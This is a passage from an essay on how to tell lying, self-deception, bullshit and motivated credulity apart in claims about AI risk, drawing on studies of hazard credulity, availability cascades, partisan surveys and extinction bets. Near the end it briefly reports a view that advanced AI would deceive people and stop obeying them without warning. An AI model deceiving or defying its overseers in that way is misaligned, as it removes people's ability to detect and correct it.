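A self-deceiver has a belief, even if he reached it in a biased way. A bullshitter either has no settled belief about what he is saying or doesn't care whether his belief is right. They therefore respond differently to unwelcome evidence. Suppose each has been saying that the risk from AI is ten per cent, and a study puts it at one per cent. The self-deceiver has to explain the study away, whereas the bullshitter can read it calmly and keep saying ten per cent, because nothing he cares about depends on whether the study is right.

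The self-deceiver's wishes affect what he believes, and he then reports the belief in good faith, while the bullshitter's wishes can affect what he says without changing his beliefs.

Bullshit can turn into sincere belief. People who repeat and defend a claim tend to come to believe it, and a bullshitter is more prone to this than most because he doesn't check whether the claim is true. If Frankfurt is right that bullshitting weakens the habit of attending to facts, someone who has spent ten years choosing sentences for their effect will find it hard to notice that he has come to believe one of them. When asked whether he believes it, he may say yes because the sentence is so familiar.

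The 2025 test helps explain how people can believe their own bullshit. If bullshit required the speaker to have no belief about his claim, he would stop bullshitting once he was convinced. Under the test, he can go on bullshitting as long as the belief makes no difference to what he says. He stops once he would withdraw the claim if he found it false. He is then sincere, but his belief is no better founded than before, because he reached it by repetition.

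Frankfurt distrusted sincerity as a substitute for accuracy. He thought that people who give up on finding out how things are often try to be true to themselves instead, as though their own natures were easier to know than the rest of the world. His essay concludes that to this extent "sincerity itself is bullshit". A campaigner makes this substitution when she is asked about a figure she has cited and replies, "I can only tell you what I honestly feel".

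### When the word is a finding

Frankfurt noted that people often use "bullshit" simply as abuse. In arguments over AI it is an easy thing to call a forecast one dislikes, and it spares the critic from having to show what is wrong with it. The charge becomes a finding if the accuser can do the following:

- Say whether the word applies to the speaker or to the text, since the two need different evidence.
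- Point to a particular statement and to the question it was supposed to answer.
- For a charge against a speaker, give evidence of how he chose the statement. It isn't enough that the claim is exaggerated, false or unwelcome, because honest people make bad claims.
- Show that the speaker presented the statement as an account of how things are, and not as a joke, a guess among friends or an admitted slogan.

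Emails that compare audience reactions to three figures but never mention where the figures came from might be good evidence of how a speaker chose a claim. A speaker who gives incompatible numbers to different audiences in the same week, or who admits a figure is wrong and keeps using it, also gives grounds for the charge of bullshit. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a badly briefed press office, and the accuser should look for one first.

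A critic can show that a text is bullshit in Cohen's sense without private evidence, such as emails, of what the speaker believed. When a company announces that safety is in its DNA, the critic can ask what the company would have to do for the sentence to be false. If nobody there can say, the sentence is bullshit, and the critic hasn't accused anyone of dishonesty. The critic should ask the same of a campaigner who says that we are summoning a demon.

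## Motivated credulity: accepting and passing on what one has not checked

Unlike a bullshitter, the credulous speaker cares whether the ten per cent figure is true. He passed it on unchecked because it suited him, and he would have asked more questions about a figure he disliked.

### "Can I believe it?" and "Must I believe it?"

The American psychologist Thomas Gilovich described how people apply different standards of proof, asking "Can I believe it?" about a claim they would like to be true and "Must I believe it?" about one they would like to be false. Almost any claim has some evidence for it, so a person who wants to believe it can stop looking as soon as she finds that evidence. Nearly all evidence also has some flaw, so a person who wants to reject a claim can usually find a reason to.

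Suppose two surveys of AI researchers come out, one alarming and one reassuring. A campaigner reads the summary of the alarming survey and shares it. She reads the whole reassuring survey, notices that only 40 people answered, and dismisses it. Her criticism is correct, but the alarming survey also had only 40 respondents, which she never checked. Someone who checked her public statements for errors would find none, because her bias affected which survey she read closely.

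In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that motives work through the strategies people use to find, construct and evaluate beliefs. People who want a particular answer use the strategies most likely to produce it, whereas those who want an accurate answer use the strategies they think most appropriate. Kunda reports that people who want accuracy also put in more effort and attend more carefully to the relevant information.

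In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this by changing what people hoped to see. They told their subjects that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. As the psychologist Dan Gilbert explains in a passage in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. All the subjects therefore saw the same thing, which was good news for some and bad for others. Those who took the unchanged strip to mean that they were ill watched it for longer before they accepted the result. Subjects could favour the conclusion they wanted just by choosing when to stop looking, without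 having to argue themselves into it.

Some of that extra checking may have been reasonable. Suppose one person in 20 has the deficiency and the test is right nine times in ten. Of 1,000 people, 50 are ill, and 45 of them get a bad result. The test also wrongly gives a bad result to 95 healthy people, so only 45 of the 140 bad results, or 32 per cent, are correct. Of the 860 good results, 855 are correct. A sensible person who didn't mind which result they got would double-check a bad one and accept a good one.

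People may scrutinise a claim because it surprises them or because they dislike it, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to explain the widely accepted finding that people scrutinise arguments that clash with what they already believe, which need not be what they want to believe. An engineer who has seen hundreds of AI systems fail at simple tasks has some reason to look hard at a claim that one of them is about to take over. A critic who accuses her of motivated reasoning has to show that she checks equally surprising claims less carefully when they suit her.

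### Why a warning gets an easier hearing

People often accept frightening claims readily, even though they might be expected to resist them as unwelcome. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, worded ten facts in two ways each, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit. Earlier German experiments by the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig had used similar pairs. "Five per cent of heart attacks are lethal" and "95 per cent of heart attacks are not lethal" are the same claim, but people find the first more plausible.

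Fessler and colleagues told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from the news and asked them to rate how likely each was to be true, from 1 to 7. No volunteer saw both versions of a fact. Statements about dangers averaged 4.74 and statements about benefits 4.34. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. The gap was about half a standard deviation both times, and no single pair of statements accounted for it.

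The researchers explain the gap by applying the error-cost argument to hearsay. For our ancestors, they argue, ignoring a true warning was usually worse than believing a false one, whereas neither mistake was reliably worse for reported benefits. The volunteers may also have interpreted logically equivalent sentences differently, because a speaker who mentions the danger is normally warning her listener, while one who mentions the benefit is recommending something.

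The experiment measured a difference between two levels of trust, either of which could be mistaken, so it doesn't show that people believe too many warnings. Because all ten statements started from facts, the volunteers were closer to the truth when they read about dangers.

In the larger sample, people who saw the world as more dangerous had a slightly stronger bias towards believing warnings. A difference of one standard deviation in perceived danger went with a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in that bias. This link is far too weak to justify dismissing a particular worrier as someone who believes anything frightening. The causation may also run the other way, with people coming to see the world as dangerous because they readily believe warnings.

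A small bias in each listener could still affect which stories survive. Fessler and colleagues had seven students classify 220 urban legends from the internet. The students identified a danger in 78 per cent of their ratings and a benefit in 24 per cent. Among 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62 and 42 per cent. Frightening stories may also spread because people notice and remember them better, and the researchers couldn't separate this effect from a greater readiness to believe them.

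Hazard credulity can benefit both people who warn about AI and people who oppose slowing it down, if they present their case as a danger. "If we slow down, a hostile country will get there first" is a warning, and so is "if we delay, people will die whom new medicines would have saved". Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that any such choice carries risks on all sides, so every precaution creates hazards of its own.

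### Sounding as though one knows

People who pass on a warning may gain by seeming more competent. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed Americans pairs of nearly identical texts, only one of which mentioned a danger, and asked which author seemed more competent. One guide to an Amazon trek, for example, mentioned leeches where the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. In the first of five online studies, the share of participants who chose the author who mentioned the danger was 73.0 per cent for the trek guide, 68.5 per cent for instructions on installing a computer program and 55.9 per cent for a stew recipe.

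The recipe result is weaker than it looks. Boyer and Parren counted anything reliably above a third as more than chance because participants could also answer "don't know", but hardly anybody did. If the baseline is instead an even split between the two authors, chance could easily produce a vote of 62 to 45.

Their other studies narrowed the effect further:

- When the rival text contained something negative but harmless, such as a complicated manual, most people still chose the author who mentioned a danger. So bad news in general doesn't explain the preference.
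- With three new products, the effect appeared for a washing machine (66.9 per cent) but not for a seaside resort (42.5) or nappies (48.8). Boyer and Parren had expected this, because in an earlier test people had seen little difference in danger between the two versions of the resort and nappy texts.
- When people read the texts one after the other and rated how useful each was, the text they read first scored about the same with a danger (5.4 out of 7) as without one (5.5). The warning helped only by comparison.
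- People who judged the authors' characters as well found the one who mentioned a danger more competent but less pleasant, and on the whole no more honest.

Boyer and Parren also excluded many participants for finishing too fast to have read the texts, including 55 of 166 in the first study.

These results concern leeches and washing machines, and Boyer and Parren only conjecture that graver dangers would have as strong an effect. If they are right, a guest who warns about AI on a television panel would seem to know more than a guest who doesn't, though viewers might like him less. They would form these impressions whether or not he had checked anything. Boyer and Parren also speculate that people seldom test a warning because doing so might expose them to the danger, so someone who passes on a false warning can still seem knowledgeable.

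### How a group becomes sure

So far each listener has judged alone. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked what happens when listeners also watch each other. They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, somebody voices a fear, others repeat it, and the repetition makes the fear easier to call to mind and so more plausible to the next person.

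In a cascade, a belief spreads through trust. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a man, Ames, who seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts, but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have called the idea silly, but takes it seriously once he sees that both believe it. Douglas notices three alarmed people and accepts the claim without further thought. Entin concludes that four friends can't all be wrong. None of the five has lied, and each has acted fairly sensibly for someone with little information of his own. Yet Entin's belief rests only on whatever evidence Ames had to begin with.

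Reputation also affects what people pass on. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may express concern in case the public later decides it was dangerous, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. She is no longer being credulous, since she doesn't believe what she says, and on most definitions she is lying. People who hear her still count her as one more worried person. The same pressure can make people play down a danger. Kuran and Sunstein describe a graduate student who tells her sceptical supervisors that a spill is less risky than she believes, then exaggerates the risk to reporters. An AI researcher with cautious friends and an impatient employer could easily do the same.

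Cascades also tend to stay inside groups. People who mainly talk to each other may ignore what outsiders tell them, so one group becomes certain that a danger is enormous while another becomes certain that it is a fraud. Someone who hears the ten per cent figure from every friend may conclude that the matter is settled, even if his friends only got the figure from one another.

A claim that spreads in this way can still be true. Kuran and Sunstein think campaigns that set off cascades often do good by getting people to discuss long-neglected problems. People can also overlook a danger because they rarely hear about it. Collisions between cars and deer killed about 100 people in the United States in 1996, but the press covered deer far less than industrial waste dumps.

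Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that Sunstein's approach to risk leaves out people's cultural values. If they are right, repetition can't fully explain why one group accepts a warning and another doesn't, and showing people where a claim came from may not lead the groups to agree.

### Ten citations and one source

Entin's mistake is easy to make with written sources. Suppose that a reader finds ten articles which all put the risk from AI at ten per cent. She begins with a 20 per cent belief that the figure is a fair reading of the evidence, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a researcher who estimates the risk for himself is twice as likely to arrive at about ten per cent if the figure is fair as if it isn't. Each such estimate then doubles the odds. With n independent estimates,

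odds afterwards = (1/4) × 2ⁿ

If all ten authors worked the figure out separately, the odds become 1,024/4, or 256 to 1. But suppose one of them made the estimate and the other nine copied it without checking. Those nine would have printed the figure whether it was fair or not, so their articles don't change the odds. The reader should count one estimate, which raises her odds only to 1 to 2.

| What the ten articles rest on | Odds multiply by | Probability that the figure is fair |
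|---|---|---|
| One estimate, which nine authors copied | 2 | 33% |
| Two independent estimates, which eight authors copied | 4 | 50% |
| One estimate, which nine authors checked slightly | about 4.7 | 54% |
| Ten independent estimates | 1,024 | 99.6% |

The third row assumes that each of the nine authors made a weak check before copying the figure, and so was 1.1 times as likely to print it if it was fair as if it was not. Nine such checks multiply the odds that the figure is fair by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. This is some evidence, but much less than nine estimates would provide, and it would be weaker still if the checks all relied on the same facts.

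The starting belief and the factor of two are invented, but any similar numbers would also give a large gap between the first row and the last. To find out which row applies, the reader has to follow the references back, and she may find that most of the ten cite each other. Reassuring articles can have the same problem, since ten of them may all rest on one company's press release.

Someone who knows that the ten articles share a source may still not discount them enough. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repetition alone made a statement seem truer, even when one person did all the repeating.

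### A market for reasons

People don't always have to find the reasons for a welcome belief themselves. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2022) argues that other people supply them and get something in return. He begins with beliefs that bring social rewards. People in a group often want to think that their side is right and its opponents are dangerous, and holding such a belief shows loyalty. Pretending to believe it would bring the same rewards but has the drawbacks of any lie, while a mistaken belief about something they can't influence does them little harm.

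But they can't just decide to hold it. Nobody could come to believe that the moon is made of cheese because they were paid to. Williams, like Kunda, holds that people can believe what they want only if they can find reasons that seem to support it. He points to evidence that people flatter themselves less about measurable qualities, and that they give up a favourite opinion when the evidence against it becomes overwhelming.

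Many people want to hold the same beliefs, so there is a demand for reasons to hold them. Writers, broadcasters and researchers compete to supply those reasons, and their audiences reward them with subscriptions, attention and status. Neither side needs to see this as a trade, since the audience thinks it is keeping informed and the suppliers may think they are reporting the facts.

The information that supports what people want to believe is often accurate. Williams cites research that American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers covered Republican politicians' scandals more than newspapers with mostly Republican readers did, and covered Democratic politicians' scandals less. A newsletter for people worried about AI could likewise report every alarming incident correctly and leave out every test that an AI system passed, while a newsletter for investors could report the passed tests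 and leave out the incidents. Someone who read only one of them could confirm that each sentence was true and still be badly misled.

Williams admits that people may choose congenial news because they trust outlets that agree with what they already have grounds to believe. His best evidence that this is not the whole explanation is that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side. He also cites a study in which people accepted that a claim favouring their party was false, but supported the party as much as before. Apparently they had used the claim to justify their support, which did not depend on it.

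Williams calls his article speculative and draws his examples from political media, so it is a guess that the same market exists for claims about AI. His account is also limited in what it could explain, because whether a piece of writing is a rationalisation, in his sense, depends on why people want it. A careful report on AI risk may give one reader an excuse to believe what she already wanted to believe and give another the evidence that changes her mind. The first reader's motives give the second no reason to distrust the report.

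### The case that people aren't so gullible

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than this suggests. We compare what we hear with what we already know, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and wishes us well. When these checks go wrong, he thinks, we have usually rejected something true. Propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless they tell people what they were already inclined to think.

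*It happened to a friend of a friend* reviews studies of small groups of soldiers and colleagues in which rumours about their own working lives were nearly always true. These rumours come with a precise source, as in "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked", so the listener can consider whether John is likely to know, and can blame him if he is wrong. By contrast, rumours after natural disasters or during ethnic violence can be extremely inaccurate.

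Mercier argues that people who seem gullible have often adopted a false claim because it justifies what they already meant to do or say, so they don't examine it closely. In 2016, many people said they believed a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child abuse ring, but almost none of them acted as if children were in danger there, though one man went in with a rifle.

Mercier and Williams disagree less than they seem to. Williams draws on Mercier's book, which describes a "market for justifications", and both expect people to be careful when a mistake would hurt them and careless when it wouldn't. People are therefore unlikely to check the ten per cent figure carefully. Most who hear it will never have to act on it, nobody can soon show that it was wrong, and it often comes without a named source to blame. A worker who hears that an AI system will replace her team in the spring is more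 likely to trace who passed the claim on.

The experiments with hazards do not contradict Mercier either, because a shift of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is slight and far from believing anything frightening.

### When it is reasonable to take someone's word

Nobody can check everything, so accepting a claim unchecked can't be a fault in itself. Clifford, who condemned the shipowner for trusting his ship without inspecting it, seems at first to disagree. In *The Ethics of Belief*, he imagines a busy man who says he has no time for the long study that certain questions need, and replies, "Then he should have no time to believe."

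Taken literally, that would rule out most of what anyone knows about medicine or history. But Clifford adds that no single person could test even a hundredth of human knowledge, and that we needn't stop relying on the rest. He also thinks we often have a duty to act on a probability when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief. So the busy man may support safety tests for AI without claiming to believe any particular figure.

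Another story in Clifford's essay is closer to public alarm than the shipowner's. Some islanders form a society that publicly accuses a religious minority of stealing children. A commission investigates and finds the accused innocent. The agitators had sincerely believed their charges, but they could easily have found the evidence of innocence if they had looked.

The agitators and the shipowner could easily have checked their beliefs, and others would suffer if they were wrong. By contrast, a person who privately accepts a cardiologist's account of her heart can't repeat the tests and has good reason to trust the person who ran them. That reason is evidence too, so her belief can be warranted although she has examined nothing herself. She is deferring rather than being credulous, because she could say why this source deserves her trust.

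The most obvious reason to trust a claim one hasn't checked is the speaker's record on past claims. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so for AI risk warnings one has to use nearer forecasts, such as what systems would be able to do by a certain year. Someone who got those right deserves more trust, though being right about next year's products is only weak evidence of being right about extinction.

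Independence matters in two ways. Sources who copied each other count as one, as with the ten articles, and a source who would say the same thing whatever the evidence adds nothing. Kuran and Sunstein describe a chemical industry spokesman who releases data suggesting that a contaminated site is safe. Listeners discount the data because of who he works for, and may even become more suspicious of the site. If he would have denied the danger in any case, his denial alone should not change their estimate of it. His data can still count as evidence, because others can check them.

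A listener can observe how a source treats corrections more easily than she can observe its motives. Clifford thought that a person who avoids the books and company that question his belief has no right to it, and a listener can find out whether a speaker publishes his mistakes or answers his best critics. She can apply the same test to whole professions. MacCoun (1998) summarises the sociologist Robert Merton's four norms of science, under which researchers judge work by impersonal criteria, share their findings publicly, set aside personal bias and subject claims to organised scepticism. Where researchers follow these norms, they have already done some of the checking that a listener would otherwise need to do.

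The last test is for the listener, who can ask how she would have treated an equally well-supported claim that pointed the other way. If she would have looked for the source of a stranger's post putting the risk at one in a million, she should also look for the source of one putting it at one in ten. It helps to set the standard before reading, for example by deciding that a survey needs at least 200 responses, because once she knows the result, she also knows which flaws it would suit her to find.

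Someone with no time to check a claim can still pass it on responsibly by naming the source, as the soldiers and office workers did. Saying "A friend sent me an article that puts it at ten per cent, and I haven't looked into it" gives the next listener a fair idea of how much evidence she has been given.

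## How to tell the states apart

A listener seldom knows how a speaker arrived at a claim, so she has to judge from what the speaker does. The table lists six things she might look at and what to expect from a speaker in each state. The entries are tendencies, and a person in any state can depart from the pattern.

| What to look at | Lying | Self-deception | Bullshit | Motivated credulity | Warranted belief |
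|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | Answer moves to his private belief | Answer hardly moves | Answer moves, often to "don't know" | Answer hardly moves, unless the money prompts a first check | Answer hardly moves |
| Reaction to a correction | Resists or gives way, whichever serves him | Looks for a flaw in the correction | Doesn't mind, and may keep using the claim | Gives up the claim, perhaps with embarrassment | Weighs the correction and revises if it is sound |
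| Checking of sources | Knows which ones to avoid | Checks unwelcome sources harder than welcome ones | Doesn't look | Doesn't look if the claim suits him | Checks both sides alike, or can say why a source deserves trust |
| Costly acts | Rare, unless something repays the cost | Likely | Rare | Possible, if the cost is small | Likely |
| Belief before the incentive | No belief at any stage | Belief usually follows the incentive | No belief needed | The claim suited him before he heard it | Belief follows the evidence, whenever the incentive came |
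| Datable forecasts | Avoids them or keeps them vague | Makes them, then explains away the misses | Makes them freely and forgets them | Repeats other people's | Makes them where the evidence allows, and counts the misses |

People often propose two tests of whether a warning is serious: whether the speaker stands by it when paid for accuracy, and whether the speaker gives it despite having something to lose. Self-deceived and informed speakers behave alike on both tests, so a speaker who passes may still have poor grounds for the warning.

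### Paying for honest answers

In surveys, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked whether the two sides really believe different things or just want to praise one party and criticise the other. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes the first of their two experiments. One group answered factual questions about politics with no reward. The other group answered the same questions and entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, where their chance of winning depended on how many answers they got right.

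In two experiments by Bullock and colleagues, unpaid participants showed the usual gap between the parties in their answers to factual questions. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting they didn't know, sharply reduced the gap. The researchers conclude that the partisan gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

Some of the unpaid respondents were probably lying, giving their party's answer when they knew the right one. Others were closer to bullshitting, because someone who repeats the Republican claim that the deficit rose, just because Republicans make it, isn't thinking about the deficit at all. Paying for "don't know" helps to tell the two apart, because a liar can switch to the better answer they have in mind, whereas a bullshitter without one does best to say "don't know". Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics but often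 recognise that they don't know.

By contrast, the debaters in the tournament study stayed about as far apart for a 50-euro prize as for a 5-euro one. In the online tournaments, the judges, who had no side to defend, answered the same questions well enough to have a 69.3 per cent chance of winning the prize. Debaters offered the large prize had a 65.3 per cent chance, a difference that Schwardmann and colleagues value at about two euros. The debaters gave up that money although they had no one to support, which suggests that they believed their answers.

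However, Bullock and colleagues compared payment with no payment, while the debaters always stood to gain something from accuracy. Unpaid debaters might have shown a wider gap, and part of that gap might have been for show.

If people's answers change when they are paid to be accurate, that doesn't prove they were lying. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review article, concludes that differences between the parties' answers are often not sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to determine what causes them. People who don't know a figure may work it out on the spot, leaning towards whatever flatters their party, and money may make them lean less. This is motivated reasoning, not lying. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports that partisans give congenial answers even when they have, or could have inferred, less flattering information. Only those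 who already have the information are misreporting it; the others have failed to think it through.

Researchers still don't know how much of the bias each explanation accounts for. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) reviews two decades of work on answers given for show and calls for experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers.

Reducing answers given for show does not necessarily make people more accurate. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes a study in which people classified statements as fact or opinion. The researchers added preliminary questions meant to discourage answers given for show, which they estimated had inflated the differences between political opponents by 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel. But respondents did not become significantly better at the task. Partisan answers are sometimes right by luck,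 so people who stop giving them can lose correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Researchers can test even a belief in the end of the world by varying when they pay people. The economist Ned Augenblick and his colleagues studied a group that wrongly expected the world to end on 21 May 2011, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016). They offered members prizes payable before or after that date. Someone certain of the date should prefer five dollars beforehand to any sum afterwards. The members' choices did not respond to changes in price, and the researchers concluded that the beliefs were extreme and sincere.

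The method works only if the person expects the catastrophe soon and gives it a high probability. A 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years comes to about 0.35 per cent a year if the risk is evenly spread. A person who believes this has reason to ask for about 0.35 per cent more to wait a year for her money, and an experimenter could not distinguish that from ordinary impatience.

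### Corrections and sources

Suppose a journalist tells a speaker that the survey behind her ten per cent figure contained a counting error. Her response is informative only if the listener can judge whether the journalist is right. An informed speaker should reject a bad correction, but to others this can look like a self-deceiver making excuses. A liar can accept the correction easily because he never held the belief, and he may seem unusually open-minded.

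The credulous speaker may also retract at once, but he will probably accept another claim from the same friend as easily as he accepted the first. Several corrections are therefore better evidence than one, especially if only some of them are welcome to the speaker. A campaigner who corrects only errors that understated the danger is treating welcome and unwelcome corrections differently.

A speaker's knowledge of sources can also mislead a listener. A liar may know the literature thoroughly to avoid exposure, and a self-deceiver can cite many papers he has read to support his view. An informed person may have checked nothing herself because she relies on someone with a good record. A listener learns more by asking which opposing source the speaker finds most troublesome, and why. A bullshitter will struggle to name one unless he has prepared for the question, and a self-deceiver will tend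 to name a weak one.

### What a sacrifice shows

Suppose an engineer gives up a fortune in company shares so that she can warn the public about AI. For illustration, we start with equal odds that she is lying, deceiving herself or holding a warranted belief. We also assume that a liar would make this sacrifice with probability 0.02 and a sincere speaker with probability 0.4, whether or not her belief was well founded.

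To update the odds, we multiply each starting probability by the probability of the sacrifice, then divide by the total:

| Explanation | Before the sacrifice | Probability of the sacrifice | Product | After the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 2.4% |
| Self-deception | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.1333 | 48.8% |
| Warranted belief | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.1333 | 48.8% |

The probability that she is lying falls from a third to about 2 per cent, but self-deception and warranted belief are still equally likely. The sacrifice is good evidence that she believes the warning but no evidence that she has good reasons to, because we assumed that a self-deceived engineer would be just as willing to make the same sacrifice.

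The result depends on how much the engineer loses on balance. If she can expect a large following, a book contract and a well-paid job with a campaign group, a liar might make the same sacrifice with probability 0.2. The probability that she is lying would then fall only to 20 per cent. A listener therefore has to weigh what the speaker gains, including rewards such as admiration, against what she gives up.

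Failing to make a sacrifice is much weaker evidence than making one, because most sincere believers don't give up a fortune for their beliefs, and many have no fortune to give up. On the same assumptions, a liar keeps the shares with probability 0.98 and a sincere speaker with probability 0.6. If the engineer keeps them, the probability that she is lying rises from 33 per cent to 45 per cent.

### Why worried people don't bet on catastrophe

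The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should trade on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests that they keep their ordinary investments and spend five or ten thousand dollars a year on out-of-the-money puts. These contracts are cheap because they pay only if a share or an index falls below an agreed level, lower than today's price, before a set date. Cowen says few worriers, if any, are buying them, and he suspects this is because they sense, deep down, that AI won't be that bad.

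One reply is that nobody can collect on the bet. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that there is little point in buying protection from people who won't be around to pay. Cowen quotes another version from the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but thinks there is some chance that it kills everyone. Betting on a fall would lose him money if the economy boomed, and winning would do him no good if everyone died.

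Cowen answers that most bad scenarios would include a period of great alarm in which the owner could cash in the puts. Some worriers expect no such period. Shapira (2026), in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, puts the risk at 50 per cent and expects AI to be the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops obeying people. Many people at a conference in Berkeley had told Cowen something similar, that the end would come as a complete surprise because advanced AI would be deceptive. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he points out that these people are in effect predicting that neither their arguments nor the events along the way will persuade investors. This should trouble anyone who thinks the evidence is growing stronger every month. But an investor might accept a ten per cent risk of extinction and still hold shares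 because the other 90 per cent looks like a boom.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and think this brings some risk of extinction. The first belief matters more financially, and its opposite is the view that AI is a bubble. Cowen replies that such purchases prove little, because shares usually earn a normal return even when the buyer's reasons are wrong.

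Whether the puts are worth buying depends on more than how likely extinction is. Take the person who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years, or about 0.35 per cent a year. Suppose that half of all such catastrophes would give her time to collect, and that a put would then pay 50 times its price. The danger from AI adds

0.0035 × 0.5 × 50 ≈ 0.09

or about nine cents, to the average payout on each dollar she spends. If sellers charge more than nine cents above what the put is otherwise worth, she is right not to buy it. For someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent within 24 years, the yearly chance is about 2.8 per cent and the extra payout is about 71 cents. Cowen's challenge is therefore much harder for such a person to dismiss, unless he expects no warning at all, in which case the extra payout is zero.

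Milder dangers are easier to trade on. The *Hindustan Times* article notes that fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped raise the price of cyber-security shares, and suggests that someone worried could bet against the debt of regional banks. Someone who makes such trades expects more hacking, but she may or may not expect extinction.

### A bet that pays in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan has found a way to bet on extinction. The optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays more if the world survives. In 2017 Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan (2026) describes a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He has paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

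Accepting the bet looks like a clear statement of belief. If Colburn could do nothing else with the money and cared only about the average result, he would break even if the chance of the world ending was 50 per cent. But the bet is also a loan. If p is the probability that the world ends and r is the yearly interest rate, above inflation, that a person in his position could earn or would have to pay elsewhere, he breaks even over about four years when

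250 × (1 + r)⁴ = 500 × (1 − p)

p is about 39 per cent when r is 5 per cent, but about zero when r is 19 per cent. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 19 per cent on a credit card could therefore take the bet without expecting the world to end. With only $250 at stake, a person might also take it for publicity or fun.

Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks a serious pessimist would. But such borrowing makes sense only if the pessimist thinks the danger is large and close. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of extinction is 0.35 per cent would be foolish to borrow at 5 per cent in the hope of never having to repay.

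Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok once called betting "a tax on bullshit", according to the *Hindustan Times* article. The description fits bets that settle quickly, because people who make claims without caring whether they are true will lose money on average. But we can infer very little about someone's sincerity from their not betting on extinction. If 95 per cent of sincere worriers and 99 per cent of insincere ones buy no put options, learning that a person bought none raises the chance that he is insincere from 50 to 51 per cent.

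### Whether the belief came first

If somebody held a belief before she had any reason to want it, that reason can't explain how she came to hold it. In the comparison of studies by Schwardmann and colleagues, learning of the commission first changed the investment advisers' beliefs about which investment the client would prefer by 34 percentage points. Nobody paid these advisers to state their beliefs honestly, so part of the difference may come from advisers stating beliefs they didn't hold.

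For public speakers, the order is harder to establish. Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against the American housing market features in *The Big Short*, calls the AI companies' recent push for a slowdown "self-serving", arguing that it makes their technology sound powerful to investors and holds back competitors. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* notes that this is an allegation, and that Anthropic, one of the companies he means, has talked publicly about catastrophic risks for years.

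The warnings predate the current market, which is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic invented them for it. But a company has a reason to sound important from the day it first looks for investors, so the warnings don't predate every possible motive. A person can have a motive even earlier, as when a student takes up a cause because her friends admire it, long before anyone offers her a salary.

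Whether a belief came before or after the incentive also doesn't show whether it is well founded. One person may take a job studying AI risk with no opinion on the subject and become alarmed after two years of careful work, while a colleague becomes alarmed because everyone at the office is. Both acquired the belief after the incentive, so you can't tell their cases apart by the dates alone.

### Forecasts with dates

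A prediction that an AI system will do a particular job without help by a certain year can be publicly shown to be wrong, but a warning that AI will "soon" be dangerous can't. Liars and self-deceivers both have some reason to prefer the vague version, but so does an honest person who doesn't know when something will happen. Human extinction may be a real danger even if no one can name the year.

The same test applies to people who offer reassurance about AI. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer refuses to take claims about AI seriously if they are only predictions. But his own view that today's predictions about AI are very unlikely to come true is also a prediction. He offers a bet on the next three years, which sets a date when others can check it.

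In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander claims that Pinker, the psychologist who criticised loose talk of self-deception, has seemed to find further progress implausible at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models, starting around GPT-2 in 2019. If Alexander is right, Pinker has made the same mistake several times. But Alexander is an opponent choosing from years of remarks, many of which Pinker may not have meant as forecasts. Speakers can avoid this kind of dispute by writing down in advance what they expect, with a probability and a date.

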